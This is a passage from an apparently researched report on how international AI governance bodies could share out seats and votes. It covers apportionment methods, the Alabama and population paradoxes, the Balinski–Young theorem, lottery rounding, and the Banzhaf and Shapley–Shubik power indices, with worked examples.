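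Guaranteeing one member a seat also means taking a seat from another. Suppose D joins the council with five million users and a right to one of the ten seats. Jefferson's method takes the seat from A, while Webster, Huntington–Hill, Dean and the largest-remainder method take it from C. These five methods all give A, B, C and D 4, 4, 1 and 1 seats respectively, so C has no more seats than D despite having 29 times as many users. Adams's method takes the seat from B and gives 4, 3, 2 and 1.

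Wunder and Cutrone (2026), in *Probability of Quota Violations in Divisor Apportionment Methods with Nonzero Allocations*, calculated how often guaranteeing every member a seat leaves another member with fewer seats than its exact share rounded down. With ten seats and three members, one of them tiny compared with the others, this happens in 11% of cases under Jefferson, 24% under Webster, 26% under Huntington–Hill, 28% under Dean and 38% under Adams. For example, if the populations are 705, 294 and 1, Webster's method with a guaranteed seat gives the largest member 6 seats, though its exact share is 7.05, and gives the others 3 and 1. Without the guarantee, Webster's method never causes such a shortfall in a three-member body.

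One remedy is to recalculate what each member is due after setting the guaranteed seats aside. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of four states, with populations of 580,000, 268,000, 102,000 and 50,000, sharing ten seats. The smallest state's exact share is 0.50 seats, but it is guaranteed one, which leaves nine for the others. The third-largest state's share of those nine is only 0.97, so it also gets its guaranteed seat. The two largest states then divide the remaining eight, with adjusted shares of 5.47 and 2.53. Because the largest state's share has fallen from 5.80 to 5.47, it no longer has grounds to complain if it gets five seats.

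A cap sets the most seats any member can hold. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) describes how a divisor method can apply both a minimum and a cap. The method starts with a divisor so high that every member has only the minimum, then lowers it to add seats one by one, skipping any member that has reached the cap. A cap of four seats would change Jefferson's result from 5, 4, 1 to 4, 4, 2, because neither A nor B could take the tenth seat. A cap of three would leave that seat empty, since three members could fill only nine. The European Parliament combines a minimum with a cap, but it has hundreds of seats to share out.

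### Why rounding matters more in a small council

C's users make up 14.4% of the total, but on a ten-seat council C would have either 10% or 20% of the seats, depending on the method. With 40 seats, all six methods would give 17, 17 and 6. With 435 seats, the size of the US House, Jefferson's method would give 187, 186 and 62, and the other five would give 187, 185 and 63, so C would have either 14.3% or 14.5% of the seats.

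The choice of method also makes little difference in the US House of Representatives. Using the 2010 census, the Congressional Research Service found that replacing Huntington–Hill with Webster would have moved one seat, from Rhode Island to North Carolina. Even the two extreme methods, Adams and Jefferson, would have moved only nine and eight seats, or about 2% of the total. This is partly because, by Janson's formula, the average bias in seats does not grow with the size of the body. Under Jefferson, C loses an average of 0.28 of a seat, which is a fifth of its entitlement in a body of ten seats but less than half a per cent in one of 435.

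Even when there are many seats, the choice of method can matter if one member is much larger than the rest. In a 100-seat example from Ernst, one state has an exact share of 91.49 and six others have between 1.10 and 1.66 each. The large state receives 88 seats under Adams, 89 under Dean, 90 under Huntington–Hill, 92 under the largest-remainder method, 93 under Webster and 94 under Jefferson. When a method rounds all six small shares in the same direction, the differences add up, and the large state gains or loses the total.

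The number of seats per member is therefore a better guide to whether rounding will matter than the total number of seats. If the General Assembly had divided the 40 seats on the UN's scientific panel among the five regional groups by number of member states, all six methods would have given Africa and Asia-Pacific 11 each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Western Europe and others six, and Eastern Europe five. Rounding did not cause the panel's actual imbalance.

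However, forty seats would be far too few for the 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. If each member had one guaranteed seat, only two would be left to allocate by size. China could then hold at most three seats, or 7.5%, although it has well over a third of the members' combined population. To reflect population more closely, the organisation would need a much larger assembly, shared seats for small countries, or votes of unequal weight.

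## Why can a growing member lose a seat?

After the 1880 census, C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the US Census Office, calculated how many seats the largest-remainder method would give each state for every House size from 275 to 350. Alabama would have received eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300, although no state's population had changed. In a letter that Young quotes, Seaton told Congress that this was "conclusive proof" that the method was "defective".

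In the Alabama paradox, a member loses a seat because the total number of seats has increased. The largest-remainder method has two related faults. In the population paradox, a member loses a seat to another that has grown more slowly or even shrunk. In the new-member paradox, the body adds exactly the seats a new member is due, yet a seat moves from one existing member to another.

### From Alabama to Oklahoma

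Alabama's eighth seat and the new 300th seat would have gone to Texas and Illinois, according to WhyDoMath's *Political Calculus*. In an earlier case, after the 1870 census, Rhode Island would have had two seats in a House of 270 but only one in a House of 280, according to JWR's *Apportionment* (2006).

Congress kept the method and looked for House sizes at which the fault did no harm. In 1882 it settled on 325 seats, where the largest-remainder method and Webster's method gave the same result. This became harder after the 1900 census. Maine would have had three seats in a House of 382, four at 383, three again at 386, four at 387, three at 389 and four from 391 onwards. Colorado would have had three seats at every size from 350 to 400 except 357, where it would have had two, and the chairman of the House committee proposed a House of 357. The bill caused an uproar. A Maine representative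 said, "God help the State of Maine when mathematics reach for her". Congress defeated the bill and adopted Webster's method with 386 seats.

The population paradox was discovered at about the same time. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) gives the example of Virginia, which had 1,854,184 people in 1900, and Maine, which had 694,466. Over the next year, Virginia grew by 19,767 people (1.1%) and Maine by 4,649 (0.7%). The largest-remainder method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine, even though Virginia had grown faster.

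Young gives a starker example from the 1960s, when North Dakota was the only state losing people. If Congress had still been using the method and had recalculated seats every year, North Dakota would have gained a seat in 1961 and Pennsylvania, which was growing, would have lost one.

When Oklahoma became a state in 1907, its population entitled it to five seats. Congress enlarged the House from 386 to 391 so that every other state could keep the same number of seats. Under the largest-remainder method, however, New York would have gone from 38 seats to 37 and Maine from three to four. This change probably never took effect, because Congress had switched to Webster's method by then.

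According to *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (2024), Germany used the largest-remainder method to divide seats among parties until 2008 and abandoned it because of the same kind of fault.

### The same faults on an AI council

All three paradoxes can occur on a council with only ten seats. The table uses members A, B and C again and shows the seats before and after each change. In the first case, the council adds an eleventh seat, while A, B and C keep their 430, 426 and 144 million users. In the second, A grows from 405 to 446 million users, B grows from 450 to 455 million, and C stays at 145 million. In the third, A, B and C stay at 405, 450 and 145 million users, D joins with 130 million, and the council adds one seat.

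| Change | Exact shares before | Exact shares after | Largest remainder | Webster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eleventh seat | 4.30, 4.26, 1.44 | 4.73, 4.69, 1.58 | 4, 4, 2 → 5, 5, 1 | 4, 4, 2 → 5, 4, 2 |
| A and B grow | 4.05, 4.50, 1.45 | 4.26, 4.35, 1.39 | 4, 5, 1 → 4, 4, 2 | 4, 5, 1 → 4, 5, 1 |
| D joins | 4.05, 4.50, 1.45 | 3.94, 4.38, 1.41, 1.27 | 4, 5, 1 → 4, 4, 2, 1 | 4, 5, 1 → 4, 5, 1, 1 |

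Under the largest-remainder method, C loses a seat because the council grew. B then loses a seat to C, although B gained five million users and C gained none. When D joins, B loses another seat to C, although neither's number of users has changed.

This happens because, for a similar percentage change, a large member's exact share moves by more of a seat than a small member's. An eleventh seat raises every exact share by 10%, which is 0.43 of a seat for A but only 0.14 for C, so C's fraction goes from the largest of the three to the smallest. In the second case, the total number of users grows by 4.6%, faster than B's, so B's exact share falls by 3.3%. C's falls by 4.4%, but that is only 0.06 of a seat, while B loses 0.15, and the method compares only the fractions. Pennsylvania lost out to North Dakota in the same way when its exact share fell from 27.576 to 27.350 and North Dakota's fell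 from 1.541 to 1.519.

Webster's method compares members' sizes directly. B's claim to a fifth seat is its number of users divided by 4.5, the point at which a quotient rounds up to five. That is 100 million before the growth and 101.1 million after it. C's claim to a second seat is 145 million divided by 1.5, or 96.7 million, regardless of how many users the other members have. B's claim was already larger than C's and the gap has widened, so B keeps the seat. If the council adds a seat while user numbers stay the same, the new seat goes to the member with the next-largest claim, and every member keeps the seats it already had.

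The same reasoning covers every divisor method. A member that hasn't shrunk can lose a seat only if the common divisor has gone up, and a member that hasn't grown can gain one only if the divisor has gone down, so the two can't happen in the same reapportionment.

Balinski and Young (1979), in *The Webster Method of Apportionment*, report that divisor methods are also the only methods that avoid the population paradox when the number of members is not three. They assume some basic requirements, such as that only the members' sizes count, not their names.

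Even Webster's method doesn't promise that a growing member will keep its seats. Suppose A goes from 440 to 442 million users, B falls from 430 to 410 million and C rises from 130 to 148 million. The total is still one billion, so A's exact share has gone up, from 4.40 to 4.42. But Webster's method moves from 5, 4, 1 to 4, 4, 2, because C has grown much faster than A. This is not a paradox, and no method could rule it out in every case. In *The Theory of Apportionment*, Balinski and Young proved that with three or more members, no method can guarantee that a member whose exact share rises never loses a seat. (They leave aside the trivial cases in which there are no seats or exactly one per member.)

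The proof is easy to see with only one seat. If three equal members compete for it, one of them gets it with a share of a third. Under the guarantee, and because names don't count, any member with more than a third would then have to get it too. But two members can each have more than a third, and they can't both get the only seat.

### The Balinski–Young theorem

Webster's method seems to solve the problem, but unlike the largest-remainder method, it doesn't guarantee that every member gets its exact share rounded either down or up. These two rounded numbers are called the member's exact-share bounds.

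Balinski and Young proved that this trade-off is unavoidable when there are at least four members and at least three more seats than members. In such cases, no method can both keep every member within its exact-share bounds and avoid the population paradox for all possible member sizes. Their proof assumed the basic requirements above. Gölz and colleagues later proved the same conflict for five members and ten seats without assuming any such requirements.

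Their short proof can be followed with an example in which one member has 824 million users and four others have 44 million each. With ten seats, the exact shares are 8.24 for the large member and 0.44 for each small one. To stay within the bounds, the large member must get eight or nine seats.

Suppose the large member gets nine seats and one small member, say the fifth, gets the tenth. Now let the fifth member grow to 222 million users while the others stay the same size. The large member's exact share drops to 6.99, so it can have at most seven seats, and the fifth member's rises to 1.88, so it can have at most two. Together they can have at most nine, so another small member, which had no seat before, must get one. That member has gained a seat and the large member has lost at least two, although neither has changed in size.

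Suppose instead that the large member gets eight seats and two small members, say the fourth and fifth, get one each. If the second and third members then shrink to one million users each, the large member's exact share rises to 9.02. It must now have at least nine seats, which leaves at most one for everyone else. At least one of the fourth and fifth members therefore loses its seat while the large member gains one, although again neither the loser nor the large member has changed in size. Both choices lead to a population paradox.

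Webster's method avoids the paradox here by breaking the bounds. It first gives the large member nine seats and a small member one. After the fifth member grows to 222 million users, it gives the large member eight seats and the fifth member two. The large member's exact share is then 6.99 seats, so eight is one more than its upper bound of seven.

The theorem concerns the population paradox, though some accounts mistakenly substitute the Alabama paradox. Balinski and Young's own "quota method" stays within the bounds and never takes a seat from a member when the body adds seats, but, as JWR points out, it still suffers from the population paradox. It might suit a body whose members' sizes hardly change, but sizes measured in AI users or chips are unlikely to be that stable.

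The theorem also doesn't apply to bodies with only two or three members. With two members, every divisor method stays within the bounds. With three, Webster's is the only divisor method that always does, according to the summary of earlier results in *Quantifying the Balinski-Young Theorem* (Wunder and Cutrone, 2025). A three-member council that doesn't guarantee anyone a seat can therefore use Webster's method to stay within the bounds and avoid the paradoxes.

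### How often does Webster's method break the bounds?

Webster's method very rarely breaks the bounds in a body like the US House. Balinski and Young drew 20,000 random sets of populations for 50 states sharing 435 seats, excluding sets in which any state's exact share was below half a seat. The method broke the bounds in 37 of them, or about once in 540. With a census every ten years, that is less than once in 5,000 years. *Apportionment and rounding schemes* cites a lower estimate from Balinski and Young, about once in 1,600 apportionments. According to *Webster's method*, the method would have stayed within the bounds every time on the actual census figures.

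The breaks also tend to be mild. Webster's is the only divisor method that never leaves one member more than half a seat above its exact share while another is more than half a seat below. In the five-member example, the large member has about one seat too many, but no other member is more than 0.37 of a seat short.

Balinski and Young concluded that always keeping the bounds is not worth giving up every method that responds sensibly to change. They seem clearly right for a large body without a dominant member. The case is weaker for an international AI body, whose members may differ much more in size than American states do. Such methods are more likely to break the bounds when one member is huge and many are tiny, as in the 100-seat example from the previous section.

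Guaranteed seats make it far more common for a member's seat count to fall outside its bounds, and adding seats does not always fix this. Wunder and Cutrone model three members, one of them tiny. As the number of seats increases, the chance that another member falls below its lower bound approaches about 19% under Webster's, Dean's and the Huntington–Hill methods, 39% under Adams's method and zero under Jefferson's.

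### Rounding by lottery

In 2004 the mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed letting chance decide which members get the leftover seats. His procedure puts the members in random order and lays their exact shares end to end along a number line, starting at a random point between 0 and 1. Each member gets one seat for every whole number that falls within its share.

Suppose the order is A, B, C, with exact shares of 4.30, 4.26 and 1.44, and the random starting point is 0.5. A's stretch runs from 0.5 to 4.8 and contains four whole numbers. B's runs from 4.8 to 9.06 and contains five. C's runs from 9.06 to 10.5 and contains one, so A gets four seats, B five and C one. Over all possible starting points, the tenth seat goes to A 30% of the time, to B 26% and to C 44%, matching the fractional parts of their exact shares.

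A lottery keeps each member within its bounds in every draw, and a member's average number of seats over many draws equals its exact share. A small counting error barely changes a member's expected number of seats. New York lost a House seat in 2020 because it was 89 residents short, but under a lottery those residents would have changed its expected number of seats by only 0.0001. Over time, a lottery would give a member with a steady exact share of 1.4 a second seat in 40% of apportionments, whereas a fixed rule could give it one seat every time.

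A lottery only partly escapes the theorem, though, because a growing member can still lose a seat through bad luck. Gölz and colleagues point out that a lottery is a random choice among fixed rules, and the theorem applies to each of those rules. So no lottery can both stay within the bounds and rule out the population paradox in every draw. They did find a lottery that stays within the bounds, gives each member its exact share on average and never produces the Alabama paradox.

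They also found a lottery that avoids the population paradox in every draw, but it doesn't keep seat counts within the bounds. For any given set of sizes, it works as if the council drew each seat separately, with every member's chance proportional to its size. On the ten-seat council, C would then have a 21% chance of getting no seat, which a member with 144 million users is unlikely to accept.

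Lotteries can also reward dishonesty. If a body corrects its figures after the draw and recalculates, a member could report too few users at first and reveal the true number only if that would win it a seat. Gölz and colleagues raise this worry about census counts. The problem is more serious for AI because the companies being counted often hold the data.

When two or more seats are left over, the choice of lottery can also change how often allies control a decision, even if each member's own chance of an extra seat stays the same. Suppose four members have exact shares of 2.5 seats each, A and B are allies, and a decision needs six of the ten seats. One lottery could round up either A and B together or C and D together, with equal probability, so the allies would hold six seats half the time. Another could always round up one member from each pair, so the allies would always hold five. Under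 both lotteries, each member has a 50% chance of a third seat.

*Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) proves that, under one lottery, an alliance's chance of reaching any given number of seats never goes down if every ally's exact share rises or stays the same and every outsider's falls or stays the same. The lottery draws a member for the first leftover seat with a chance proportional to its fraction, p. It draws members for the other leftover seats with chances proportional to p/(1 − p), and starts again if the same member comes up twice. The paper also proves a limit for cases where one alliance's members all gain, another's all lose, and everyone else's shares can move freely. With seven or more members, no lottery that keeps the bounds and the correct averages can always ensure that at least one of the two alliances' prospects move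 in the right direction.

The main drawback of a lottery is probably political. A government that loses a seat on a ten-seat council loses a tenth of the votes until the next draw, and has to explain at home that it lost the seat by chance. Lotteries look more promising for posts that rotate often. Gölz and colleagues discuss a proposal to choose by lot which EU countries nominate European commissioners. If each term's draw is independent, a country due a post in a quarter of all terms has a 32% chance of getting none in four terms. Their method, cumulative rounding, links the draws so that the number of posts a country has received is always its total entitlement so far, rounded down or up. The same country would then have exactly one post after four terms and exactly two after eight.

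### Which AI bodies are exposed?

The paradoxes can arise only when a formula recalculates the number of whole seats each member gets from changing figures. The UN's scientific panel has whole seats but no formula, and the EU AI Board gives every country one representative, so the paradoxes can't arise in either body.

A council that divided its seats by number of users, computing power or stock of advanced chips would risk taking a seat from a growing member. Virginia's population grew by about 1% in the year that would have cost it a seat, and use of an AI system can grow by more than that in a month. The council's figures would soon be out of date, so it would have reason to recalculate often, and each recalculation could move a seat from a faster-growing member to a slower-growing one.

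The new-member paradox matters most for organisations that are still growing, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization. If that organisation set up a smaller council and divided the seats among regions by the largest-remainder method, each new signatory could move a seat from one region to another while belonging to neither. Writing a divisor method into the founding agreement would prevent this, and Webster's method is the natural choice because it has the least bias.

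Bodies whose members cast votes of unequal weight can avoid the problem, because they don't have to round. If A, B and C each cast a percentage of the votes equal to their share of users, the growth in the second example would take B from 45.0% to 43.5% and C from 14.5% to 13.9%. Both decline because A has grown faster, but C, whose number of users hasn't changed, loses a larger proportion of its weight. The EU Council's population test works this way, since it adds up the populations of the countries in favour. Where a body uses a formula to round its weights to whole numbers, the paradoxes can return, but losing one vote in several hundred matters much less than losing one seat in ten.

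## Why is a share of the votes not a share of the power?

Giving members unequal votes avoids most of the rounding that whole seats require, but it doesn't divide influence in proportion to the votes. Suppose three members of an AI council have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The second member has 49 times as many votes as the third, but the two have the same power. Either can pass a proposal with the first member's support, and neither can pass one without it, even if they vote together.

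Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik wanted to detect mismatches between a member's share of the votes and their share of the power. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), they warned that a voting system can favour some members without its designers knowing or intending it.

### Winning groups and swings

A weighted voting game consists of a list of members, a weight for each of them and a threshold. Researchers would write the council above as [51; 50, 49, 1], with the threshold first. A group of members wins if its combined weight reaches the threshold. The group is simply everyone who votes yes on a proposal, and they need not have agreed on anything beforehand. (Most of the literature calls it a coalition, a word that Felsenthal and Machover avoid because it suggests a lasting alliance.)

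If the members are A, B and C, in order of weight, they can vote in eight ways:

| Members in favour | Votes | Result | Members with a swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Fails | – |
| C | 1 | Fails | – |
| B | 49 | Fails | – |
| A | 50 | Fails | – |
| B, C | 50 | Fails | – |
| A, C | 51 | Passes | A, C |
| A, B | 99 | Passes | A, B |
| A, B, C | 100 | Passes | A |

A has three swings, while B and C have one each. A also belongs to every winning group, so it has a veto. It is not a dictator, because it can't pass anything alone. A member with no swings would be a dummy, as Luxembourg was in the early European Economic Community.

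Some rules are weighted voting games even though nobody wrote them that way. A resolution in the UN Security Council needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Napel (2017) points out in *Voting Power* that, if we ignore abstentions, this is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and every other member one, with a threshold of 39.

Other rules can't be expressed with a single set of weights. Suppose a council has two governments and two companies, and a proposal needs at least one of each in favour. If each government pairs with a different company, both pairs can pass a proposal, but the two governments can't pass one by themselves, and neither can the two companies. The two winning pairs contain the same four members as the two losing pairs, so their combined weights would have to be equal. But the winning pairs would need a combined weight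 of at least twice the threshold, and the losing pairs would need less than that. Both power indices can still be calculated for such a council, because they require only a list of the winning groups.

### How the two indices count

The raw Banzhaf index is a member's number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of members and 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of ways the others can vote. A, B and C therefore score 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The normalised index is the member's share of all swings. A has three of the five swings and B and C have one each, so their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%.

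The raw index is the probability that a member can change the result by changing its own vote, if every other member votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. A member's probability of being on the winning side is one half plus half its raw index. That is 7/8 for A, 5/8 for B and C, and 1/2 for a dummy, which is on the winning side only by luck.

Nobody expects governments to vote at random, but the American lawyer John Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, defended the assumption that all combinations of votes are equally likely. He argued that no one can know in advance which combinations will occur most often, so someone judging whether a rule is fair should treat them all alike and set aside inequalities that come from how people choose to use their votes.

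The Shapley–Shubik index instead counts the orders of joining in which each member's vote turns a losing group into a winning one. A, B and C can join a group in six orders. B's vote makes the group a winning one only in the order A, B, C, and C's only in the order A, C, B. A's vote does so in the other four. The index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

For larger bodies, it is easier to calculate the index from the swings. Each swing in a winning group of s members adds (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! to the member's index, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. In the three-member council, this is 1/6 for a group of two and 1/3 for the group of three. A has a swing in each of the two winning pairs and the only swing in the full group, so its index is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. The two indices use the same swings but weight them differently. With five members, a swing in a group of one or five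 adds six times as much to this index as a swing in a group of three.

Shapley and Shubik's orderings can represent how keen members are on a proposal. The keenest joins first, and the member who completes the majority can demand concessions because it is the one the others most need to win over. In 1977, the mathematician Philip Straffin found another interpretation, which doesn't depend on the order in which members join. Suppose that all members support a given proposal with the same probability, p, and that p varies from one proposal to the next, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so that some proposals appeal to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone. B can change the result only if A is in favour and C is against, which has a probability of p(1 − p), or 1/6 on average. A can change it if at least one of B and C is in favour, which has an average probability of 2/3.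 These averages are the Shapley–Shubik values. If each member instead has its own independent p, the result is the raw Banzhaf index.

The choice between the indices therefore depends partly on how similar the members' views are. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, use the Shapley–Shubik index because they think that one government's support for a bill makes others more likely to support it. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, object that Straffin's model treats members as clones, an assumption about their behaviour that doesn't follow from the voting rule. Neither model describes a council divided into rival camps, though such a division seems quite likely in an AI body that includes both the United States and China.

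At least in weighted voting games, the two indices never rank members in opposite orders. Napel notes that a member with more votes always scores at least as high on both indices as a member with fewer.

### How one vote can change the result

Raising or lowering the threshold can change the division of power even if every member keeps the same votes. The table shows this for the council with 50, 49 and 1 votes as its threshold rises.

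| Threshold | Combinations that pass | Raw Banzhaf index (A, B, C) | Banzhaf shares | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 of 8 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 52 to 99 | 2 of 8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 100 | 1 of 8 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 33% each | 1/3 each |

If the threshold rises from 51 to 52, C loses all its power and B's share of the power more than doubles. Each member's power then stays the same until the threshold reaches 100, so a negotiator who got it raised from 60 to 80 would not have changed anyone's power.

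The normalised index can also mislead. In the table, C's share rises from 20% with a threshold of 51 to 33% with a threshold of 100, but only because A loses power. C's chance of changing the result is a quarter in both cases. Felsenthal and Machover therefore warn against using Banzhaf shares to compare a member's position under two rules. The raw index is the right measure for that comparison.

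The raw index does not separate how often a member can block a proposal that would otherwise pass from how often it can rescue one that would otherwise fail. The sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring the two separately in 1971. With a threshold of 51, C can block one of the three passing combinations and rescue one of the five failing ones. Under unanimity, it can block the only passing combination but rescue only one of the seven failing ones. A country would prefer unanimity if it mainly wants to stop an AI body from restricting its companies, but not if it wants the body to act.

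Small changes in the votes can matter just as much. Suppose the threshold stays at 51 and A gives one vote to C, so that the weights become 49, 49 and 2. Any two members can now pass a proposal, so all three have equal power. If B gives one vote to A instead, the weights are 51, 48 and 1, and A is a dictator. Moving one vote out of 100 can reduce A's share of the power from 60% to 33% or raise it to 100%. *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem* (Kurz and Napel, 2012) gives a similar example in which an arbitrarily small change in weights creates a dictator.

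The mismatch between votes and power is usually smaller when there are more members and none of them dominates. In an example from Napel, five members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a decision needs 51. Their Banzhaf shares of power are 44%, 20% and 12% for each of the other three. The Shapley–Shubik index differs from these shares by no more than one percentage point.

With 13 members, shares of power can almost match shares of votes. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US constitutional convention of 1787, feared that large states would have more power in the House than their seats implied if each state's representatives always voted together. His general point was correct, but Felsenthal and Machover note that he had no grounds for complaint here. The largest state had only 10 of the 65 seats, and power would have been almost exactly proportional to seats.

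### When a member leaves

A member of an organisation can lose power when another member leaves, even though its share of the votes rises. The mathematician Werner Kirsch gives a simple example in a 2016 commentary on Brexit. Three states have 4, 3 and 3 votes and decide by simple majority. Any two can pass a proposal, so all three have equal power. If one of the states with three votes leaves, the state with four can outvote the other on everything. The remaining state with three votes now has 43% of the total instead of 30%, but its share of the power has fallen from a third to zero.

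The result depends on how the founders wrote the threshold. A simple majority means six of the original ten votes but only four of the remaining seven. If the treaty had fixed the threshold at six votes, the two remaining states would both have to agree to every decision, so each would have half the power. A new AI organisation whose members may come and go should calculate how power would be divided under both rules before choosing one.

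Members can also change the division of power without leaving. If B and C in the 50-49-1 council agree to always vote together, they have 50 votes, the same as A. Neither side can reach the required 51 votes alone, so the pair has half of the power, although B's and C's separate Banzhaf shares add up to only 40%.

### Influence or a share of a prize

The choice of power index also depends on whether power means influence over the result, as in the Banzhaf approach, or an expected share of a prize, as in the Shapley-Shubik approach. Felsenthal and Machover call the first I-power and the second P-power.

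Suppose an AI council votes on whether companies must test their models before releasing them. The result affects the public and all members, including those that voted against it, and the winners have nothing to divide. Coleman argued that this is normal in a collective body, and that a prize for the winners is the exception. The council would be closer to the exception if it had a fixed amount of computing time to distribute and any majority could keep it all. Members would then care less about the proposal than about belonging to the majority and getting a share of the computing time in return for their votes.

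The prize interpretation also requires agreements that members can enforce, but in a secret ballot nobody can check whether a partner has kept its promise. The interpretation also covers only relative power. Three equal members can each expect a third of the prize under either majority rule or unanimity, although they have less influence under unanimity.

Even when there is a prize, the Shapley–Shubik index may not give the right shares. Napel considers another measure, the nucleolus, a compelling alternative for votes on dividing a surplus. The nucleolus is the division that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied group of members. In the 50-49-1 council, it gives A the whole prize. A needs only one partner, so if B asks for a share, A can turn to C instead, and B and C bid each other down to nothing. The Shapley–Shubik index gives B and C a third of the prize between them.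 Felsenthal and Machover suspect that no consistent measure of prize power exists.

The choice of index matters most in a body with one large member and many small ones. Suppose an AI project copied ITER's division of votes, giving one member five votes and six others one each, and decided by simple majority. The large member could change the result unless the other six all voted the same way. If the six voted by tossing coins, they would all agree in only 2 of 64 cases, so the large member's raw Banzhaf index is 97% and its Banzhaf share is 84%. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 71%, because the six agree much more often under Straffin's common probability.

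*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF's Board of Governors, uses only the Banzhaf index, citing the economist Dennis Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to underestimate the largest member's influence in such bodies.

Most existing AI bodies give advice, set standards or adopt rules, so the more relevant kind of power is influence over the result. That makes the raw Banzhaf index seem the better starting point. The Shapley–Shubik index is a useful check on how much the answer depends on the coin-tossing assumption. In the ITER example, the large member has most of the power on either index, but the small members' combined share is 16% on Banzhaf and 29% on Shapley–Shubik.

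### Computing the indices for large bodies

A computer can list every combination of votes for a small council, but the number of combinations doubles with each new member. There are about 134 million for the EU's 27 governments, 275 billion for the 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization and more than 10⁵⁷ for the UN's 193 members.

The usual shortcut is to count how many combinations produce each total number of votes, without listing the combinations themselves. To find A's swings in the 50-49-1 council, one multiplies a factor for each of the other members:

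(1 + x⁴⁹)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x⁴⁹ + x⁵⁰

Each exponent is a number of votes that B and C can cast together. A has a swing if that number is between 1 and 50, because the total is then below 51 without A's 50 votes and at least 51 with them. Three of the four terms qualify, which matches the table. In a large body, many combinations have the same total, so the computer needs to store far fewer numbers than there are combinations. Adding a second variable to record the size of each group gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

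Earlier algorithms needed a number of steps proportional to nq to find every member's Banzhaf index, where n is the number of members and q is the threshold. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduced this to roughly n + q log q, and reduced the time for the Shapley–Shubik index from n²q to nq log q. (They divide swings by 2ⁿ, so their raw Banzhaf figures are half those given here.) These methods slow down when the weights are very large, as with exact populations, but rounding populations to the nearest 100,000 mostly avoids this. For arbitrarily large weights, both indices are NP-hard to compute, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

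Random combinations of voters often give a good enough estimate of a Banzhaf index. If a voter's raw index is 25%, an estimate from a million combinations would be within about 0.1 percentage points of it 95% of the time.

In a case Banzhaf describes, New York's highest court ruled against two weighted voting plans for county boards and told the boards to supply computer analyses of each member's power. It held that practical experience with the plans could not replace these analyses. The US Supreme Court later rejected weighted voting in favour of districts with equal populations, according to Felsenthal and Machover, and American interest in measuring voting power declined.

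### Choosing votes to produce the intended power

Founders usually know how much power each member should have and need to find voting weights and a threshold that produce it. Often no exact solution exists, because a small body has only a few possible voting rules that produce different outcomes. With two members, either one member decides every vote alone or the two have equal power, so no rule can divide power 3:1.

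With three members, only four divisions of Banzhaf power are possible, ignoring which member gets which share: 100-0-0, 50-50-0, 60-20-20 and equal thirds. None of these closely matches the earlier AI council, whose members had 43%, 42.6% and 14.4% of all users. The division with the smallest total difference between power and share of users is 50-50-0, which gives the third member no power. Equal thirds would probably be easier to defend, even though the total difference is larger.

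The number of possible voting rules grows quickly as members join. Kurz and Napel list 25 different weighted voting games for four members, 1,111 for six and almost a billion for nine. But no rule comes close to some divisions of power. If two members should hold 75% and 25% of the power and everyone else none, the best rule for three members is off by a total of 40 percentage points. With 16 members, the best rule is still off by 37.8 points, according to *On the inverse power index problem* (2012). Adding minor members helps very little because, as Kurz (2014) explains in *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees*, when a few members hold nearly all the Banzhaf power, their shares must be close to a division that is possible in a committee of only those members.

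For more ordinary targets, there is a simple approximation by Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski. It sets each member's weight, w, equal to its intended share of the power and the threshold at

½(1 + √(sum of all w²)).

If each member votes by coin toss, the weight in favour averages half the total, and this threshold is one standard deviation above that. A member can change the result when the others' votes in favour fall short of the threshold by no more than its own weight. The bell curve of possible totals is almost a straight line near the threshold, so a member's chance of changing the result is roughly proportional to its weight.

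Kurz and Napel tested the formula on the EU Council's membership at different dates, with targets based on the square root of population. For the six members of 1958, the formula missed the targets by a total of 9.1 percentage points, compared with 30.0 for a threshold of 50% and 5.2 for the best possible rule. For the 27 members of 2011, the formula missed by less than 0.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the 50% threshold. The formula seems good enough for a body of that size, but a small council should compare all possible rules. For example, for the three-member council with 43%, 42.6% and 14.4% of users, the formula gives a threshold of 81%, which makes the smallest member a dummy.

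The formula's threshold also changes whenever the weights do. Kurz and Napel doubt that politicians would accept a threshold that was 65% one year, 61% the next and 67% after that. They suggest using an average threshold that depends only on the number of members. For larger bodies where accuracy matters more, a program can adjust the weights step by step and keep each change that brings power closer to the target, although it may stop before it finds the best rule.

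A lottery could match any intended division of power exactly, though few governments would join a council that used one. The council would draw one member for each decision, with probabilities of 43%, 42.6% and 14.4%, and that member would decide alone.

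## What has the EU Council shown about voting power?

Countries in the Council of the EU have had unequal votes since 1958. Governments have changed the voting rule at almost every enlargement, and researchers have calculated each member's power under every version. The rule matters because about 80% of EU legislation passes by qualified majority, a threshold between a simple majority and unanimity (Szczypińska, 2018, *Who Gains More Power in the EU after Brexit?*).

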